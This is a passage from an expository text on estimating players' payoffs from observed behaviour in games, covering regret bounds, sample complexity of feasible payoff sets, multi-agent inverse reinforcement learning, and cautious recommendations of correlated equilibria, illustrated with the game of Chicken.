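rounds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret in the log exceeds the true regret by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In Chicken, the weights are x and y, and player 2 has two rules for deviating. With δ = 0.05, the log of 300 rounds gives ε = 0.18, which raises the limit on x/y to about 3. This is a much weaker conclusion than 1.15.

The bound is more useful in large games, because the agent has to estimate only the average gain from each rule, not the probability of every joint action. The road network with seven drivers and four routes has four features and 84 rules that switch one route for another. Although the drivers have thousands of joint actions, the bound requires less than twice as many rounds there as in Chicken for the same ε and δ.

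These calculations assume that every round is an independent draw from the same distribution. Players who are still learning violate this assumption, and the frequencies of their actions may never converge. Lomys and Magnolfi (2024), in *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, therefore base the tolerance on the players' learning algorithms. Computer scientists have proved how quickly regret falls under many such algorithms, so an observer who knows the type of algorithm can calculate how much regret could remain after a given number of rounds. An observer who assumes less about the feedback the algorithms receive has to allow more regret, which leaves a larger set of possible payoffs.

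Lomys and Magnolfi applied this method to the largest sellers on Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones. They assumed only that sellers had low regret, meaning that no seller could have earned systematically more by committing to one fixed price for each level of its costs. They estimated average markups of $21 to $51 per phone, lower than those of centralised resellers. The estimate is a range because this assumption is consistent with more than one level of costs.

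### How far the estimated set is from the true one

The usual measure of error in an estimated set of payoffs is its Hausdorff distance from the true set. This is the farthest that any payoff vector in either set lies from the nearest vector in the other. The distance is small only if the estimated set comes close to every vector in the true set and contains nothing far from all of them. With y fixed at 1, the true set for Chicken contains every x from 0 to 1, while the set estimated from the log of 300 rounds contains every x from 0 to 0.92, so the Hausdorff distance between them is 0.08.

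In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara and colleagues work out how many rounds an observer needs to make this distance small when two players choose independently and follow a Nash equilibrium. All payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and the distance between two payoff vectors is the largest difference between corresponding entries. Their method treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and returns all payoffs for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

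#### Why exact equilibria can be impossible to learn from

The method handles rarely used actions poorly. As noted earlier, if player 1 always gives way and player 2 always dares, the agent learns only that b ≥ a, but if player 2 gives way even once in a million rounds, the agent must conclude that b = a. The vector with b = 1 and a = −1 fits the first behaviour, but every vector that fits the second differs from it by at least 1 in some entry. Changing player 2's action in one round in a million therefore moves the payoff set by a distance of 1.

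No method can avoid this problem. A log of 100,000 rounds has a 90 per cent chance of containing no case of player 2 giving way, and the agent would need about three million rounds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. But player 2 might give way once in a billion rounds instead. Barbara and colleagues prove that the required number of rounds is at least of order

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)),

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and π is the probability of the rare action. As π approaches zero, this number grows without limit, so no fixed amount of data is enough for every exact equilibrium.

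The jump comes from actions that a player never uses, not from joint actions that never occur. P never recommends a crash, but if it did so with a tiny probability, the lower limit on x/y would rise only slightly above zero. Each player uses both actions often under P, so the standard error of the estimated limit shrinks at the normal rate, from about 0.14 after 300 rounds to about 0.01 after 60,000.

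#### When players use every chosen action often enough

One solution is to assume that players use each action either never or with at least some minimum probability π_min. Barbara and colleagues prove that the required number of rounds is then of order

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of actions each player has, and ε is the largest acceptable Hausdorff distance. The first term is the number of rounds needed to see every action that the players use. The second is the number needed to estimate how often they use it. With ten actions, π_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 300. The second is about 1,300 for ε = 0.1 and 130,000 for ε = 0.01.

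To prove that this many rounds are enough, Barbara and colleagues take any payoffs that fit the true behaviour and adjust them slightly to fit the estimated behaviour. Suppose player 1's true probability of giving way is one half, but player 1 gives way in 52 per cent of the logged rounds. With payoff gaps of 1/12, player 2 would then seem to gain 0.0033 on average by daring, instead of being indifferent. Subtracting 0.0033 from both of player 2's payoffs for daring restores indifference. In general, the adjustment never has to exceed four times the total error in the opponent's estimated frequencies, and that error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

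The proof that fewer rounds would not be enough uses behaviours that are hard to tell apart but imply payoff sets more than ε apart. The formula contains ε² for the same reason that estimating a coin's bias to within ε takes about 1/ε² tosses.

#### Approximate equilibria

The other solution is to let each player forgo a small average gain α. If player 2 gives way with probability π while player 1 always gives way, player 2 loses π(b − a) on average. An agent that allows a loss of α therefore concludes that b − a is at most α/π. The gap can't exceed 2 anyway, so the agent learns nothing from the rare action when π is below α/2, and the payoff set no longer jumps.

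The required number of rounds is then of order

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α).

With ten actions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 13,000 for α = 0.1 and 130,000 for α = 0.01. A small α makes the task harder because the payoff set is sensitive to actions with probabilities close to α/2. Suppose α and ε are both 0.1. If player 2 gives way 5 per cent of the time, b − a can be as large as 2, but at 6.5 per cent the limit is about 1.54. The agent must tell these two rates apart to get the set right, and it learns about them only in the few rounds when the rare action might occur.

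The proof that this many rounds are enough again adjusts payoffs to fit the estimated behaviour. If a player seems to miss out on a gain g larger than α, multiplying all its payoffs by α/g reduces the apparent gain to α. This changes the payoffs by at most an amount proportional to the error in the estimated gain divided by α. A simple bound on that error would give a formula with α² in place of α, which would require 13 million rounds in the example with α = 0.01.

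Barbara and colleagues get a better bound by noticing that a player who loses at most α on average can't often take very bad actions. For example, actions that each lower the player's payoff by 2 have a total probability of at most α/2. The frequency of a rare event varies less from log to log than that of a common one, which removes one factor of α. Actions that never appear in the log add a further term of order √n · log(1/δ)/(εα), which is small when ε is below about 1/√n.

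An observer can use this approach even if the players are in an exact equilibrium, because their true payoffs also belong to the larger set that allows a loss of α. However, this larger set is less informative.

#### Correlated equilibria

Barbara and colleagues leave correlated equilibria for future work, and no later paper appears to have provided matching rates as of December 2026. Their impossibility result still applies, because independent play is a special case of correlated play in which both kinds of equilibrium impose the same conditions on payoffs. Their guarantees don't extend to correlated play because they rely on estimating each player's n probabilities separately. A recommended distribution has n² probabilities, so the number of rounds needed may grow faster with n. Waugh and colleagues' bound covers correlated play, but it limits the error in regret rather than the distance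 between payoff sets.

### What a small error costs

Suppose the agent trusts the log of 300 rounds and chooses the largest ratio it allows, x/y = 97/105. Its estimate of player 2's payoffs is (5, 5.92, 1, 0)/12, which differs from the truth in one entry, by 0.006. The agent now proposes the distribution that would maximise the total payoff under this estimate. It believes that (C, C) can be slightly more likely than (D, C), so it proposes

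(105, 105, 97, 0)/307, or about (0.342, 0.342, 0.316, 0).

When player 2 is told to play C, player 1 has also been told to play C with probability 105/202. Player 2's true expected payoff is therefore 3.08/12 from obeying and 3.12/12 from daring, so it dares. Since it also dares when told to, it never gives way.

If both players had obeyed, the proposal would have raised their total payoff by 0.3 per cent compared with P. But if player 1 obeys and player 2 always dares, they crash in 32 per cent of rounds, and player 1's expected payoff falls by 83 per cent, from 4/12 to 0.68/12. A tiny error in one payoff causes this drop because it is just large enough to change which of two actions player 2 chooses.

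Any agent that optimises using an estimate runs this risk. The best distribution usually leaves some player indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so an error in the wrong direction leads that player to disobey. An agent that instead uses the tolerance of 0.078 allows for ratios up to 1.15 and makes (D, C) correspondingly more likely than (C, C).

| Proposal | Total payoff if both obey | Player 2's response when told C |
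|---|---|---|
| Best under the estimate, (0.342, 0.342, 0.316, 0) | 8.03/12 | Dares |
| P | 8/12 | Indifferent |
| Best with the tolerance, (0.318, 0.318, 0.364, 0) | 7.95/12 | Strictly prefers to obey |

The safety margin lowers the total by 0.6 per cent compared with P, which is a small price for avoiding the crashes.

### Games with several moves

In many games, the players' actions also affect the situation they face next, so a mistake in the first round can put them in a bad situation for a long time. Machine-learning researchers call these Markov games, and call the payoffs in each round rewards. Each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ < 1, so a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, or 100 if γ = 0.99.

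If the estimated rewards are nearly right everywhere, players who follow an equilibrium of the estimated game can gain little by deviating in the true game. Suppose every estimated reward is within ε of its true value and the agent knows how situations change. No player can gain by deviating in the estimated game. In the true game, a player's totals from deviating and from not deviating can each differ from their estimates by at most ε/(1 − γ), so deviating can gain the player no more than 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 2, while a reward of 1 in every round would total 100. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version that also covers errors about how situations change.

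However, observed play rarely makes the estimates accurate everywhere. If one player always takes the same action, the other's behaviour provides no information about the rewards it would get if the first player acted differently. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters can each go after a stag or a hare, and an observer sees both choose the stag. The observer learns only that neither hunter would gain by switching to the hare alone. Rewards that fit this behaviour can create equilibria that the true game doesn't have, such as one hunter chasing the stag while the other chases the hare.

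In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi extend the example to a game where the first round affects later rewards. Two players each choose between two actions in the first round. If they match, they get an immediate reward and then 1 each in every later round. If they don't match, they get nothing in any round. An observer sees both players choose the first action and finds rewards for which this is an equilibrium. The observer has never seen a mismatch, so the estimated rewards can wrongly assign 1 per round after a mismatch.

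Under the estimated rewards in the proof, a mismatch is an equilibrium. If new players adopt it, each could gain more than 1/(1 − γ) in the true game by matching the other. With γ = 0.99, that is more than 100. The estimated rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly, and more data on the same behaviour would not have helped.

The observer could avoid this by requiring the rewards to fit every equilibrium of the true game. In Chicken, an observer that saw the players use both pure equilibria and the mixed one would learn that x = y and that neither gap is negative. But players may only use one equilibrium, and computing the others requires knowing the rewards that the observer is trying to find.

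#### How randomness helps

Freihaut and Ramponi propose observing players in an entropy-regularised game like the one described earlier. These players occasionally take every action in every situation they reach, so their behaviour also contains information about mismatches. In simulations of the matching game, rewards inferred from this behaviour created no new pure-strategy equilibria and correlated more strongly with the true rewards than those inferred from a Nash equilibrium.

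Freihaut and Ramponi also argue that regularisation leaves only one equilibrium, so the observer needn't ask which one the players will choose. In Chicken, however, this is true only if λ is low enough to make the players fairly random. Some ambiguity remains, because one regularised equilibrium doesn't determine the reward for each joint action.

Freihaut and Ramponi show that an observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if the data come from two sufficiently different environments and each reward is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and another that depends on the opponent's. This additive assumption would not suit Chicken, because it implies that daring changes player 2's payoff by the same amount whatever player 1 does, so x = −y. If player 2 obeys P, this equality can hold only if both gaps are zero.

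The amount of data needed can also be very large. If the observer can sample every situation and joint action at will, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples is proportional to

1 / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴),

where ε is the acceptable gain from deviating in the regularised game and Δ is the probability of the rarest action. Halving Δ multiplies the bound by 16, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by more than 10,000. Rare actions matter so much because the observer has to divide by their probabilities to infer the rewards, which magnifies any error in the estimated frequencies. For zero-sum games of this kind, Liao and colleagues prove a bound on the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated reward sets. Their bound also requires more data when the features in the reward model are nearly redundant.

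Inferring rewards can still be better than copying behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi had two simulated agents cross a three-by-three grid. Copying the experts' moves did well at first in the original grid. When they placed an obstacle in the middle, the copied strategy left one agent unable to reach its goal. Strategies computed from the inferred rewards adapted better as the number of samples grew.

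### Acting on the whole set

An agent can keep the whole feasible set of payoff vectors instead of choosing one estimate, and recommend only distributions that player 2 would obey under every vector in the set. Barbara and colleagues point out that keeping the set also lets an analyst add assumptions later, such as symmetry, without starting again.

In Chicken, the agent can do this by hand. If it knows P exactly, the feasible gaps satisfy y ≥ x ≥ 0. Every such pair is a sum of non-negative multiples of two extreme cases, x = 0 with y = 1, and x = y = 1. Obedience inequalities are linear, so a distribution that works for both extremes works for the whole set. A player 2 with x = 0 and y = 1 would not play D if there were any chance of a crash, so (D, D) must have probability zero. A player 2 with x = y = 1 would obey only if (C, C) were no more likely than (D, C). The agent must also be willing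 to obey, so (C, C) must be no more likely than (C, D).

These three conditions allow P and distributions such as (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0), as well as a coin toss between the pure equilibria. They exclude (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), which the true player 2 would disobey. They also exclude (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), which the true player 2 would obey, so these cautious conditions sometimes exclude recommendations that would have worked.

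In larger games, a computer can solve one linear program for each obedience inequality in the proposed distribution. Each program finds the feasible payoff vector that most violates its inequality. If none of the programs finds a violation, the player would obey under every feasible payoff vector.

Waugh and colleagues' condition for predicting behaviour, which allowed only P in Chicken, is stricter because it also covers payoff vectors that don't fit the observed behaviour. They justify it by proving that if a prediction violates the condition, the players would prefer their original behaviour under some payoffs. An agent that is confident that P is an equilibrium can ignore those vectors, which gives it more distributions to choose from.

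The loss from caution depends on the true payoffs. With the payoffs in the running example, P has the largest total of any correlated equilibrium, so the cautious agent loses nothing. If player 2's payoffs were (5, 6, 1, −1)/12, the best distribution would be (2/5, 2/5, 1/5, 0), with a total of 8.2/12. A cautious agent would still recommend P, whose total is 8/12, about 2.4 per cent less.

The agent can't usually apply this approach to player 2's welfare, because the amounts w(i), which depend only on player 1's action, remain unknown. But they cancel if player 1 takes each action as often as before. Suppose the agent proposes replacing P with (0, 2/3, 1/3, 0). Player 1 gives way two thirds of the time under both distributions, but under the new one player 2 always dares when player 1 gives way. This changes player 2's expected payoff by x/3, which isn't negative for any feasible vector.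 So the agent can be sure that player 2 would not be worse off, even though it doesn't know player 2's payoff from any joint action.

The number of safe recommendations also depends on how much the agent can learn from the observed behaviour. If the agent had only seen player 1 give way and player 2 dare, it would know that x ≥ 0 and nothing about y. Player 2 might then prefer either action when player 1 dares, so the agent could not safely recommend any distribution in which player 1 ever dares. It could not safely recommend (C, C) either, because player 2 might prefer to dare. The only recommendation that every feasible player 2 would obey is the behaviour the agent had already seen.
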